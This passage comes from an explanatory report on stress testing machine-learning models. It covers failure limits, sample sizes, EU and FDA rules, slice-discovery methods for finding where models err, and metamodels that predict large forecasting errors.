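A team can rank conditions by both frequency and severity, test each one alone, and then test the pairs that are likely to occur together, such as cataracts and undilated pupils. Ten conditions make only 45 pairs. When money or time runs out, the team should publish what it did not test. If an untested condition could cause serious harm, the safest course is to exclude it from the planned use, for instance by sending customers with sudden loss of vision straight to a specialist. After launch, the team can add conditions revealed by incidents to the list.

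### Setting the failure limit

The team should set its failure limits before it sees any results, because afterwards it is tempting to choose limits that the model already meets. It also needs separate limits for missed cases and false alarms, because a model that refers everybody misses no cases but raises a false alarm for everyone who didn't need referral.

One kind of limit is a clinical minimum. If 500 of 10,000 customers need treatment and the medical advisers will accept at most 50 misses, the model must catch at least 90% of those who need treatment (a sensitivity of at least 90%). Requiring this under every stress condition prevents good results on easy photographs from making up for bad ones on hard photographs. A clinical minimum relates directly to harm, but somebody has to justify the number. It can also be unreasonable for a stress condition in which specialists do badly too,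 so it helps to have them assess the same photographs.

A second option is to set a maximum drop from the score on the in-distribution test set, such as 0.05 in AUC. This is easy to apply because it needs no judgement about harm, but that is also its weakness. A model that falls from 0.70 to 0.66 passes and one that falls from 0.95 to 0.89 fails, although the second is much better at ranking patients under stress. Some loss is also unavoidable when a condition removes information, as when a photograph is very dark.

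If nobody knows how large an error must be to cause harm, the team can set the limit at a percentile of past errors, such as the 90th, as researchers do when they stress test forecasts. About 10% of ordinary cases will then exceed the limit, so the team checks whether a much larger share does under the stress condition. Because the limit is based on the model's own past errors, a poor model gets a more lenient one.

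Contrastive tests need a limit on the share of the model's answers that may change. Ideally, none would change when the alteration to the input has no medical meaning. For two real photographs of the same eye taken minutes apart, a more realistic limit is how often a specialist's answer changes between them.

### How many cases the test needs

A test on a few patients can easily give the wrong verdict. If a model is right for a proportion p of n independent cases, the standard error of that proportion, which measures how much it would typically vary from one sample to another, is

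SE = √(p(1 − p)/n).

With 20 patients and 80% accuracy, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/20) = 0.089, or about 9 percentage points. The 95% Wilson confidence interval, which suits small samples, runs from 58% to 92%, so 20 patients are too few to tell whether the model meets a minimum accuracy of 85%.

Yata, Jena and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial debiasing for age-equitable diabetes prediction*, compared an ordinary diabetes model with one designed to work more equally across age groups. Only 13 of the 154 patients in their test set were over 50, and nine of those had diabetes. The ordinary model caught five of the nine and the other model caught seven, so a difference of two people raised sensitivity by 22 percentage points. The exact 95% confidence intervals for the two sensitivities are 21% to 86% and 40% to 97%. When the researchers repeated the work with five other random splits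 of the data, the gap in sensitivity between age groups shrank in three, grew in one and stayed the same in one.

To plan a test, a team can turn the formula around. For a 95% interval of about ±d, it needs

n ≈ 1.96² × p(1 − p)/d².

If the expected rate is 80%, a margin of error of 10 points requires 62 cases, 5 points requires 246, and 2 points requires 1,537. Halving the margin requires four times as many cases.

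Only patients with the disease count towards n when measuring sensitivity. If 5% of pharmacy customers need treatment, testers must photograph about 4,900 customers to find 246 who do. If those 246 must also have cataracts, and one customer in 20 has them, the number rises to nearly 100,000, assuming the two conditions are unrelated. Stress testers therefore search for such patients directly, for instance in eye hospital records.

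The number of cases needed also depends on how far the model's true performance is from the minimum. A careful rule is to pass the model only if the whole 95% interval lies above the minimum, fail it if the whole interval lies below, and otherwise collect more cases. Suppose the minimum sensitivity is 85%. The test needs about 360 diseased patients to give a model with a true sensitivity of 90% an 80% chance of passing, but only about 80 if the true sensitivity is 95%.

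If failure is defined as a drop in score beyond some limit, the uncertainty in both the ordinary score and the stressed score matters. Suppose accuracy is 90% on 1,000 ordinary patients and 84% on 100 different patients under stress. The drop is 6 points, with a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1/1,000 + 0.84 × 0.16/100), or about 3.8 points. The 95% interval runs from a gain of about 1 point to a loss of about 13, so the true drop could be above or below a limit of 5 points. Testing the same patients with and without the stress condition usually gives a more precise estimate.

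For severe failures, the hoped-for result is none at all. The standard error formula then gives zero, which would wrongly suggest certainty. The correct calculation asks how high the failure rate r could be while still leaving a 5% chance of seeing no failures in n independent cases:

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, so r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The approximation works because −ln 0.05 is very close to 3. With no failures in 20 cases, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 15% (13.9% by the exact formula), which is too high to be reassuring for a model that might miss advanced eye disease. Lowering the bound to 1% takes about 300 cases without a failure. With one failure, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, so the team would need roughly 470 cases to reach 1%.

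These formulas assume that cases are independent, but photographs of the same person are not. If 100 people contribute three photographs each and the correlation between errors on the same person's photographs is 0.5, the 300 photographs carry about as much information as 300/(1 + 2 × 0.5) = 150 independent ones. Generated cases can make this problem much worse. Pias and colleagues derived nearly all their artificial patients from five real ones, so even thousands of them do not show how the results would vary with different starting patients.

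The bound also applies only to cases like those in the test. If the team picked the hardest photographs it could find, the failure rate on them is not the rate to expect in the pharmacies. A team that tests many conditions needs to allow for one of them failing by chance.

### What regulators require

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk to have an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout their life. They must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise from their surroundings, and makers must state their accuracy in the instructions for use. Article 9 requires makers to test them against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined in advance. The Act gives no numbers, so makers have to choose and defend their own failure limits.

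These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for products under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

The later date applies to most medical AI. The law firm Taylor Wessing explains that medical devices and in vitro diagnostics, which analyse samples such as blood, come under Annex I. The high-risk rules apply to them if device law requires an independent body to assess the product, as it does for most diagnostic software. The earlier date may apply to some medical systems, because Annex III includes the triage of emergency patients.

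A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply has to comply with these duties only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. The amendment also lets the European Commission limit particular requirements where a product law listed in Section A of Annex I, such as the medical device regulations, already gives equivalent protection.

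The rules for devices may change again before 2028. The European Commission's *Proposal for a regulation to simplify rules* (2025) would revise the medical device regulations and the list in Annex I. A specialist quoted by RAPS, a professional body for regulatory staff, said the device regulations would take precedence over the AI Act and effectively absorb its requirements for medical AI. The TÜV-Verband, which represents German technical inspection companies, warns that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients.

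The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medical devices, and its main document on AI in these devices, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), is still a draft. It recommends what makers should submit to show that their devices are safe and effective, and how they should manage risk throughout a product's life. The draft is not binding, and the FDA has marked it "Not for implementation". *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that finalising it is among the agency's top priorities for the 12 months from October 2026.

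Michelle Tarver, who heads the FDA's device centre, said in April 2026 that developers must train AI on data that reflect the intended patients and should validate it in those patients, MedTech Dive reported. For the pharmacies, that would mean testing on their own customers and not only on hospital patients. But if 50 in 10,000 customers have advanced disease, a representative sample of 1,000 would include only about five people with it. The team could follow the recommendation with such a sample and still learn almost nothing about the most serious failure, so it would need extra cases.

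The FDA has already finalised *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which covers plans in which a maker describes future changes to a model in advance. Once the agency has authorised a plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application each time. Such a plan should include repeating the stress tests on every retrained version. The agency is still working out its approach to devices that use generative AI. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked for public comments on how to assess their risks, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards.

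## Finding the groups of cases on which a model does worst

A team that already has test cases with correct answers can also find stress conditions by working back from the model's mistakes. Recorded attributes, such as age or scanner, are a sensible place to start because they are quick to check and easy to explain.

### Recorded subgroups and missing labels

Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, tested a model that uses census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They measured its errors by log loss, which is 0 when the model is certain and right, and 0.69 when it gives everyone a 50% chance.

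| Subgroup | People | Log loss | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 30,000 | 0.35 | |
| Women | 10,000 | 0.22 | −0.29 |
| Men | 20,000 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Bachelor's degree | 5,000 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Master's degree | 1,600 | 0.49 | 0.23 |
| Doctorate | 400 | 0.56 | 0.33 |

The loss rises with each further degree. It is highest for people with doctorates, who make up little more than 1% of the data.

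The effect size compares a subgroup S with everyone outside it, S′:

φ = √2 × (ψ(S) − ψ(S′)) / √(σ²(S) + σ²(S′)),

where ψ is the average loss and σ² is the variance of the individual losses. A value of 1 means that the two averages are about one standard deviation apart. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. People in professional occupations have a higher loss than men (0.45), but their effect size is only 0.18. Everyone outside the male subgroup is a woman, and the model does unusually well on women, which makes the contrast for men larger.

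A model can also do reasonably well on each attribute separately but badly on a combination of them. Checking every combination by hand soon becomes impractical, and many combinations contain only a few cases.

Some important groups have no label. *No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon et al., 2020) describes a chest X-ray model that was much worse at recognising a collapsed lung when the patient had no chest drain. Doctors commonly treat a collapsed lung with a drain, so a patient who has one has usually been diagnosed already. The patients without drains are the ones who need the model, but the dataset recorded only whether the lung had collapsed, so splitting the results by every recorded attribute would not have revealed the problem.

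### Searching combinations of recorded attributes

When the attributes are recorded but the combinations are too many to check by hand, a program can search them for slices. A slice is a set of cases that have something in common and a high error rate. Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, give each candidate slice S a score:

score = α(ē(S)/ē − 1) − (1 − α)(n/|S| − 1).

Here ē(S) is the average error in the slice, ē is the average error across all n cases, and |S| is the number of cases in the slice. The first term raises the score of slices with high average error, and the second lowers the score of small slices. The tester chooses α, the weight on error, and the program returns the highest-scoring slices, leaving out any that score zero or less.

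Suppose the pharmacy chain that wants to screen customers for diabetic eye disease tests its model on 20 photographs, and the model gets five wrong.

| Camera | Eye drops | Age | Photographs | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handheld | No | 65 or over | 3 | 3 |
| Handheld | No | Under 65 | 3 | 1 |
| Handheld | Yes | 65 or over | 2 | 0 |
| Handheld | Yes | Under 65 | 2 | 0 |
| Fixed | No | 65 or over | 2 | 0 |
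| Fixed | No | Under 65 | 2 | 0 |
| Fixed | Yes | 65 or over | 3 | 1 |
| Fixed | Yes | Under 65 | 3 | 0 |

The overall error rate is 25%. It is 40% for the handheld camera, 40% without drops and 40% for customers aged 65 or over, so the single attributes give no reason to suspect one more than another. The combinations are more informative. For the handheld camera without drops, the error rate is 4/6, or 67%. With α = 0.7, the score is

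0.7 × (0.667/0.25 − 1) − 0.3 × (20/6 − 1) = 1.17 − 0.70 = 0.47.

| Slice | Photographs | Error rate | Score, α = 0.7 | Score, α = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handheld | 10 | 40% | 0.12 | 0.52 |
| Handheld, 65 or over | 5 | 60% | 0.08 | 1.18 |
| Handheld, no drops | 6 | 67% | 0.47 | 1.47 |
| Handheld, no drops, 65 or over | 3 | 100% | 0.40 | 2.57 |

At α = 0.7, the worst slice is the handheld camera without drops. At α = 0.95, the value Sagadeeva and Boehm used in most of their experiments, the worst slice is the three older customers within that slice. The smaller slice has a higher error rate, but three photographs are very weak evidence, so a tester should try several values of α and see which slices keep appearing. The weight α must be above 0.5. A slice's total error cannot exceed the total for the whole dataset, so ē(S)/ē can never exceed n/|S|, and at α = 0.5 no slice can score above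 zero.

The table allows 26 slices: 6 single attributes, 12 pairs and 8 triples. SliceLine doesn't need to score them all, because adding a condition can only remove cases and errors. Suppose the team wants only the worst slice, with α = 0.7 and a minimum of three photographs. The search goes like this:

1. Score the six single attributes. The fixed camera, the use of drops and being under 65 have one error each and score −0.72.
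2. Discard every combination that includes one of those three. It can contain at most one error, and its score cannot exceed −0.72. This removes 16 slices.
3. Score the three pairs that remain. The best is the handheld camera without drops, at 0.47.
4. Work out the best possible score for the last triple. Two of the pairs it belongs to have only three errors, so at best it has three errors in three photographs, which would score 0.40. That is less than 0.47, so the search can stop.

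After scoring nine slices, the program is guaranteed to have found the best one. This method avoids much more work on large datasets. Sagadeeva and Boehm searched a day of online advertising data with 192 million rows and more than 75 million attribute values. Only 209 of those values were common enough to meet the minimum size, and searching combinations of up to six attributes took less than 45 minutes on a computer cluster.

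Slice Finder, by Chung and colleagues, instead starts with slices defined by a single attribute. It reports those that have a large enough effect size and pass a significance test, with a correction for false alarms from testing many slices, and adds conditions only to slices that did not qualify. This keeps the descriptions short, but Sagadeeva and Boehm object that it can miss the worst slices. In the pharmacy example, if the table had ten times as many photographs in the same proportions, the handheld camera, the lack of drops and the older age group would each have an effect size of 0.74. Slice Finder would report all three separately and never test the handheld camera without drops, where the effect size is about 1.6.

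Both programs need categories, so the tester first has to divide ages and other measurements into ranges. A slice that straddles two ranges is harder to find. SliceLine also ignores slices below a minimum size, which by default is 32 cases or 1% of the data, whichever is larger. For 10,000 pharmacy customers the minimum is 100, so the program would not report a problem confined to the 50 with advanced eye disease. A team has to define such groups in advance and collect more cases, or try to make up the shortfall with synthetic test data.

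### Clustering images together with the model's errors

To find groups in images or text, which have no table columns to search, researchers first convert each case into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that similar cases get similar numbers. They then look for clusters of embeddings where the model often makes mistakes.

Sohoni and colleagues' method, GEORGE, takes its embeddings from the model under test. It uses the numbers in the network's second-to-last layer, from which the final layer computes the answer. They argue that any group on which the model does much worse must be at least partly separable from the other cases by these numbers. If collapsed lungs with and without drains had the same distribution of numbers in that layer, the final layer would be equally accurate on both.

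GEORGE first compresses the embeddings to fewer dimensions, then clusters the cases within each class, for example all the collapsed lungs. Standard clustering often missed small groups, which frequently had the most errors. GEORGE therefore splits the data into more clusters than seem necessary and filters out the spurious ones. Accuracy in the worst cluster then provides an estimate of accuracy in the worst unlabelled group. Across four image tasks, this estimate closed more than half the gap between overall accuracy and true accuracy in the worst group.

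Spotlight searches the embeddings for dense regions where the model's loss is high, according to Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, built on that idea. Domino works in three steps:

1. Embed every case with a separate model trained on pairs of images and text, such as CLIP. Such a model gives an X-ray and a phrase that describes it similar lists of numbers.
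2. Fit a mixture model, which assumes that each case came from one of several slices. Each slice has a typical embedding, a typical mix of true answers and a typical mix of predictions.
3. Average the embeddings in each slice, subtract the average for its most common class, and look up the phrase whose embedding best matches the difference.

The fitting step maximises

Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(Sⱼ) P(zᵢ | Sⱼ) [P(yᵢ | Sⱼ) P(ŷᵢ | Sⱼ)]^γ,

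where zᵢ is the embedding of case i, yᵢ is its true answer, ŷᵢ is the prediction and Sⱼ is a slice. The tester sets γ. At zero, the formula ignores errors and groups cases only by how similar they are. At a high value, it puts all the false alarms in one slice and all the missed cases in another, even if the images have little else in common. The choice is much like the one between size and error in SliceLine, except that here a high error rate competes with coherence.

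### How researchers score these methods

Nobody has a complete list of a real model's weaknesses, so researchers plant some and check whether a method finds them. Eyuboglu and colleagues created 1,235 such tests from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. In some tests, they made one type of case rare in the training data. In others, they made an irrelevant feature correlate with the answer, as chest drains do with collapsed lungs. In others still, they gave one type of case many wrong labels. Some tests used trained models, and others used simulated predictions with errors concentrated in the planted group.

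The usual measure is precision at 10. A method ranks the cases in each slice it returns by how typical they are, and precision at 10 is the fraction of the top ten that belong to a given planted group. If eight do, the precision at 10 is 0.8. Each planted group gets the score of the slice that matches it best, and the method's overall score is the average over all planted groups.

The researchers built every planted weakness, or slice, around a recognisable concept, but Domino identified only 36% of these slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. It gave the slice's exact name in 35% of tests.

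The advantage of Domino's mixture model depended on the type of failure. On photographs with rare groups or wrong labels, it scored 0.639 with CLIP embeddings, about twice the next-best method's score. When the planted failure was a misleading correlation, it did worse than sorting the cases by true answer and prediction. Any team can do that sorting in a few minutes, so it is a sensible first step.

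On photographs, embeddings from outside models also scored nearly 15 points higher in precision at 10 than the tested model's own. The difference was much smaller for misleading correlations, probably because a model that relies on a feature must represent it internally. A group can be separable in the model's own embeddings, as Sohoni and colleagues argue, but still be hard for a clustering program to find.

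Precision at 10 covers only the first ten cases in a slice and doesn't measure how much of the planted group the method missed. A method that returns 20 slices gets a perfect score if one of them is right, although someone would have to read all 20 to find it. Returning more slices also raises the score by chance. If the planted group makes up 20% of the test data, ten random cases score 0.2 on average, but the best of five such sets averages about 0.35. Finding a real weakness that nobody planted doesn't raise a method's score.

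### What the newest methods add

CB-SLICE, which Konforti and colleagues published in May 2026, works only on concept bottleneck models. These models first predict concepts that people can understand, such as "webbed feet" or "lake in the background", and then compute the answer from those concepts alone. The method changes one concept at a time to see which ones most influence the wrong answers. It then clusters the misclassified cases by their predicted values for those concepts. The explanation of a slice therefore comes from quantities that the model used, whereas Domino gets its phrases from a separate model.

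Konforti and colleagues also measured purity, the share of the whole matched slice that belongs to the planted group. The table shows results for models trained to predict the concepts first and then the answer.

| Benchmark | Precision at 10: CB-SLICE | Precision at 10: best other method | Purity: CB-SLICE | Purity: best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds on land or water | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
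| Celebrity faces | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Cats and dogs | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Sums of two digits | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.56 |

The bird results show that precision at 10 can be misleading. Domino's precision at 10 was 0.72, close to CB-SLICE's, but only 17% of the cases in its matched slices belonged to the planted groups. A researcher could have got the right idea from the first ten pictures, but using the whole slice as a test set would have meant testing mostly cases from outside the planted group.

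The explanations can also point to causes of error other than the one researchers usually assume. In one slice of errors on this bird benchmark, the model had wrongly predicted the concept "medium size", which in these data belongs almost entirely to water birds. Researchers commonly attribute errors on this benchmark to the background, because most land birds in the training data appear on land, but the model correctly classified about 80% of the land birds on water.

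The method requires someone to label the concepts, and the lists in these tests included the planted ones, such as the background or the colour red. A hospital that doesn't know why its model fails can't be sure that its list contains the cause. None of the four benchmarks was medical. A hospital that buys an ordinary classifier would also have to build a concept bottleneck model to use the method.

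Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (February 2026) adapted Domino to medical data in *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation*. They combined embeddings of chest X-rays with embeddings of the radiologists' reports and of the metadata that the X-ray machine stores with each image. They planted one failure in each of three classifiers. The collapsed-lung classifier relied on medical devices in the image, the enlarged-heart classifier was trained on few side views, and the classifier for any abnormality was trained on wrong labels for frontal views. The table shows average precision at 10 over 100 repetitions.

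| Data used to find slices | Misleading devices | Rare side views | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 0.567 | 0.621 | 0.667 |
| Image and metadata | 0.638 | 0.761 | 0.687 |
| Image, report and metadata | 0.568 | 0.742 | 0.513 |
| Report and metadata | 0.551 | 0.852 | 0.744 |
| Metadata | 0.538 | 0.909 | 0.364 |
| All errors, without slices | 0.472 | 0.301 | 0.672 |

Adding metadata to the image improved the score for all three failures, but adding the report as well lowered it each time. The best score, 0.909, was for rare side views, but the metadata include the view, so a team could have found that failure by splitting the error rate by view. For wrong labels, only half of the combinations that Liu and colleagues tried did better than pooling all the errors. The planted group made up 20% of each test set and the researchers reported the best of up to five slices, so chance alone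 would give a score of about 0.35.

*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts with descriptions instead of clusters. A language model generates reasons why a system that locates objects in images might fail, such as "bicycle lying on the ground". A second model rates how well each object fits the description, and the method keeps the description only if errors become more common as the fit improves. On the researchers' own benchmark, precision at 10 was 0.73, compared with 0.63 for the best earlier method. However, they built the benchmark by replacing the systems' predictions outside the known slices with the correct answers, which removed the unrelated errors that would complicate a search in practice.

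### When better models do worse

Slice discovery examines one model at a time, but a hospital may have to choose between several, and the one with the best average performance may not be the best for all of its patients. Earlier benchmark studies found that models usually rank in roughly the same order of accuracy on new data as on the original data. Researchers call this pattern "accuracy on the line" because plotting the models' new accuracy against their old accuracy gives nearly a straight line. It suggests that a hospital can safely pick whichever model did best elsewhere.

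Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, tested whether the pattern holds for all of the new cases or only for their average. Their method, OODSelect, searches for a set of new cases on which the order reverses:

1. Train many different models on data from the original setting and measure each one's accuracy on held-out cases from there.
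2. Run all the models on the new cases. Record Zᵢⱼ = 1 if model i is right about case j, and 0 if it is wrong.
3. Give each new case a weight sⱼ between 0 and 1. The accuracy of model i on the weighted selection is Σⱼ sⱼZᵢⱼ / Σⱼ sⱼ.
4. Adjust the weights to make the correlation between original accuracy and accuracy on the selection as low as possible. A penalty, λ(S − Σⱼ sⱼ)², keeps the selection close to a chosen size S.
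5. Check the correlation on models that played no part in the selection.

The researchers trained 1,800 models on four collections of chest X-rays to tell whether an image showed any abnormality, then tested them on 71,433 images from a fifth collection. Across all the new images, the correlation between the models' accuracy on the original data and their accuracy on the new data was 0.86. But across a selection of 55,000 new images, about three-quarters of them, the correlation was −0.60, meaning that models that had been more accurate on the original data tended to be less accurate on the selection.

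Several checks make it unlikely that the search produced a negative correlation by luck, which was a risk with so many images to choose from. The correlation stayed negative for models that the researchers had kept out of the search, even when those models had a different type of architecture, although it was weaker. Randomly selected images still gave a strong positive correlation. The images that most models got wrong gave a correlation near zero, so OODSelect had not simply collected the hardest cases.

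The size of the reversed selection varied widely between datasets. When only correlations below −0.3 were counted, it was about half of a set of online comments, 40% of the tissue images from one hospital and 6% of a set of sketches. In *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, Jarvis (2026) quotes one of the researchers, Marzyeh Ghassemi, as saying that the best average model "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data".

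The correlations don't support a statement that strong. A negative correlation means that better models tended to do worse on the selection, not that the top model came last, and it doesn't show how much worse they did. Suppose model A is right for 80% of 750 patients and 90% of another 250, while model B is right for 82% and 70%. Model A is more accurate overall, at 82.5% against 79%, but two percentage points less accurate on three-quarters of the patients. A hospital might reasonably still choose A, but it would need to know the size of the difference and who the 750 patients are.

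Salaudeen and colleagues could only partly describe the affected patients. X-ray models that did better overall did worse on patients with conditions of the pleura, the lining around the lungs, and on those with an enlarged heart or central chest area. But one label for pleural conditions applied to 68% of the selected images and 61% of all the new images, a difference too small to identify the patients at risk. OODSelect lists particular X-rays but gives no rule for deciding whether the next patient resembles them.

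Few hospitals could train 1,800 models to repeat the search, but a hospital with three or four candidate models can compare them within each recorded subgroup. If the models rank differently in a group that matters than they do overall, average performance is a poor basis for choosing between them.

### Whether a slice means anything to a clinician

A program can return a set of X-rays with a 60% error rate in which a radiologist sees nothing in common. The hospital then can't warn its staff about those patients, or ask another hospital for more like them. Eyuboglu and colleagues report that when people looked for a shared attribute in each group found by earlier methods, the groups often matched no concept that an expert in the field would recognise. Even when a group did have a common attribute, people could find it hard to spot.

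Automatic descriptions of slices can be wrong. For a slice of women's faces that a model had misclassified, Konforti and colleagues found that Domino suggested the word "man" and another method suggested "native". Salaudeen and colleagues used language and vision models to describe their selections, and one description called a collection of ordinary photographs "x-ray or radiographic". They concluded that the approach did not give consistent results. Domino's 35% success rate at naming slices measures how often its descriptions agreed with a label. It doesn't show whether the descriptions would help a doctor, and Eyuboglu and colleagues left controlled studies of whether people can act on them to future work.

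Some descriptions make sense only to someone with clinical knowledge. In the experiment with wrong labels on frontal X-rays, the word that stood out in the error slices was "portable". A radiologist would know that portable machines take frontal views, but other readers might think the word is irrelevant.

A team can test a description before relying on it. One clinician looks at images from the slice, mixed with correctly classified images of the same disease, and writes down what sets the slice apart. A second clinician, who has seen neither the slice nor the model's answers, uses that description to sort new images. If the model's error rate is similar on images that match the description and images that don't, the description has missed whatever causes the failures.

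A slice that nobody can describe may still reflect a real weakness. Salaudeen and colleagues point out that AI systems can predict a patient's race from a chest X-ray using features that people have not been able to see. The team can keep such a slice as a test set and check whether retrained versions of the model do better on it. In the meantime, though, the team will not know which patients to protect.

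## Predicting large errors from the properties of a time series

Knowing where a model failed in the past helps with a new case only if someone can tell in advance that the case is similar. One solution is to train a second model to predict when the first will make a large error. Inácio and colleagues did this for time series, which are measurements repeated at regular intervals, such as a hospital's monthly admissions. They call the second model a metamodel and the method MAST (Meta-learning and data Augmentation for Stress Testing).

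### How MAST works

The first model is a forecaster that predicts the next 12 months of a series from the previous 12. Inácio and colleagues trained it on many series at once, then built and tested the metamodel as follows:

1. Hide the last 24 months of every series. Train the forecaster on the earlier months and forecast the first 12 hidden months.
2. Compute the forecaster's error on each series.
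3. Summarise the earlier months of each series as 42 numbers, called features, which describe properties such as its trend and how irregular it is. Leave out the forecast months, because nobody has them when making a real forecast.
4. Find the 90th percentile of the errors. Label every series above it a large error and the rest ordinary.
5. Add synthetic examples of large errors, because only a tenth of the real examples have that label.
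6. Train the metamodel to predict the label from the features.
7. Move forward a year. Retrain the forecaster with the extra 12 months, recompute the features and let the metamodel score each series for its risk of a large error. Then compare the scores with the actual errors in the final 12 months.

To use the finished metamodel on a new series, a team only has to compute its features and read off the score.

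The error measure is the symmetric mean absolute percentage error (SMAPE). For h months with actual values yₜ and forecasts ŷₜ,

SMAPE = (100%/h) × Σₜ |ŷₜ − yₜ| / ((|ŷₜ| + |yₜ|)/2).

If a hospital expects 120 admissions in a month and gets 80, the error for that month is the difference, 40, divided by the average of the two numbers, 100, or 40%. Some software divides by their sum instead, which halves every score, so figures from different papers aren't always comparable.

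SMAPE lets a team compare errors on large and small series, but it affects which errors count as large. If a clinic forecasts three cases of a disease and sees one, the error is 100%. If a hospital forecasts 1,000 admissions and gets 1,200, the error is only 18%, although the hospital may be 200 beds short. A team concerned with bed shortages would do better to set the threshold for a large error as a number of beds.

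### Synthetic examples of large errors

SMOTE, the synthetic minority over-sampling technique, creates new examples of a rare class by interpolation. It picks a rare example xᵢ, picks one of its nearest neighbours xⱼ from the same class (usually from the closest five), and places a new point between them:

x_new = xᵢ + λ(xⱼ − xᵢ), where λ is a random number between 0 and 1.

Suppose two series with large errors have the feature values (2.0, 0.4) and (3.0, 0.8). If λ is 0.25, the new example is a quarter of the way from the first to the second, at (2.25, 0.5). MAST labels it a large error as well.

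ADASYN (adaptive synthetic sampling) uses the same interpolation as SMOTE. According to Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026), in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, it changes only how many new points each rare example produces. Rare examples with more ordinary cases among their nearest neighbours produce more. If four of series A's five nearest neighbours are ordinary but only one of series B's five is, ADASYN divides 100 new points between them 4 to 1, giving A 80 and B 20, whereas SMOTE would give each of them 50.

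The new examples are only rows of features, with no monthly values, so the forecaster is never run on them. Inácio and colleagues describe this step as simulating conditions that lead to large errors, but nobody knows whether the forecaster would fail under those conditions. A point between two difficult series could describe an easy one. This is a greater risk with ADASYN because it adds the most points around isolated failures, some of which may be due to chance. Neither method can reveal a kind of failure unlike those already in the data. A stronger test would generate whole series with the chosen features and measure the forecaster's error on them.

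### Results on 49,794 monthly series

The data came from three collections used in past forecasting competitions: M3 with 1,428 monthly series, M4 with 48,000 and Tourism with 366. The forecaster had a lower average error than a simple method that repeats last year's values, so the large errors came from a model that was useful on average. The table shows the metamodel's AUC for telling series with large errors from ordinary ones.

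| Collection | No synthetic examples | SMOTE | ADASYN |
|---|---|---|---|
| M3 | 0.516 | 0.678 | 0.728 |
| M4 | 0.566 | 0.709 | 0.713 |
| Tourism | 0.730 | 0.761 | 0.787 |

Without synthetic examples, the metamodel was barely better than chance on M3. When ADASYN was used to generate them, it predicted large errors moderately well in every collection. The AUC generally fell as the threshold for a large error rose, so the metamodel was worse at predicting the most extreme failures.

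The improvement on M3 is much bigger than this kind of resampling usually produces. In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) retrained clinical risk models on ten datasets covering 605,842 patients. SMOTE lowered the AUC by about 0.01, and duplicating rare cases lowered it by 0.002. Intharah and colleagues also report that independent studies find smaller benefits from synthetic examples when the learning algorithm is strong. MAST's metamodel uses a strong algorithm, gradient-boosted decision trees.

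It is also odd that the metamodel without synthetic examples did best on Tourism, by far the smallest collection. Its settings may have been poorly suited to the unbalanced data in M3 and M4. A team could check this by giving large errors more weight in training instead of adding synthetic examples. If that also raises the AUC to about 0.73, the synthetic examples are unnecessary.

Chance could explain the smaller improvement on Tourism, but the improvement on M3 is too large for that. If a tenth of the 366 Tourism series had large errors in the final year, the test included only about 37 such series, and the 95% confidence interval around 0.787 runs from roughly 0.70 to 0.88.

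Intharah and colleagues estimate that 37% of studies that apply SMOTE create synthetic examples before separating the training and test data, which lets information about the test cases leak into training. Inácio and colleagues avoided this by testing MAST on a later year, but they used the same series that they had used to train the metamodel. Their results show how well the metamodel predicts next year's errors on familiar series, and it may do worse on a series from a new hospital.

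### Deciding which forecasts to reject

Suppose a team has forecasts for 1,000 series and wants to reject the riskiest ones. The table below assumes that 100 of the 1,000 forecasts will have large errors. It also assumes that the metamodel's scores follow two bell curves of equal width, one for series with large errors and one for the rest. The centres of the curves are 0.87 standard deviations apart, which gives an AUC of 0.73.

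| Forecasts rejected | Large errors caught | Ordinary forecasts rejected | Large errors among forecasts kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 18 | 32 | 8.6% |
| 100 | 29 | 71 | 7.9% |
| 200 | 47 | 153 | 6.6% |
| 400 | 70 | 330 | 5.0% |

Rejecting 100 forecasts at random would catch about 10 large errors, so catching 29 is an improvement. But 71 of the 100 rejected forecasts had no large errors, and 71 large errors remain among the 900 forecasts the team keeps. To halve the rate of large errors from 10% to 5%, the team has to reject 400 forecasts.

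If an analyst reviews each rejected forecast and corrects every large error among them, reviewing the first 100 is worthwhile when a large error costs more than about 3.4 times as much as a review. The next 100 reviews catch only 18 more large errors, so they are worthwhile only when an error costs more than about 5.6 times as much as a review. Real metamodels with the same AUC can rank more or fewer large errors near the top, so a team should make this table from its own past forecasts.

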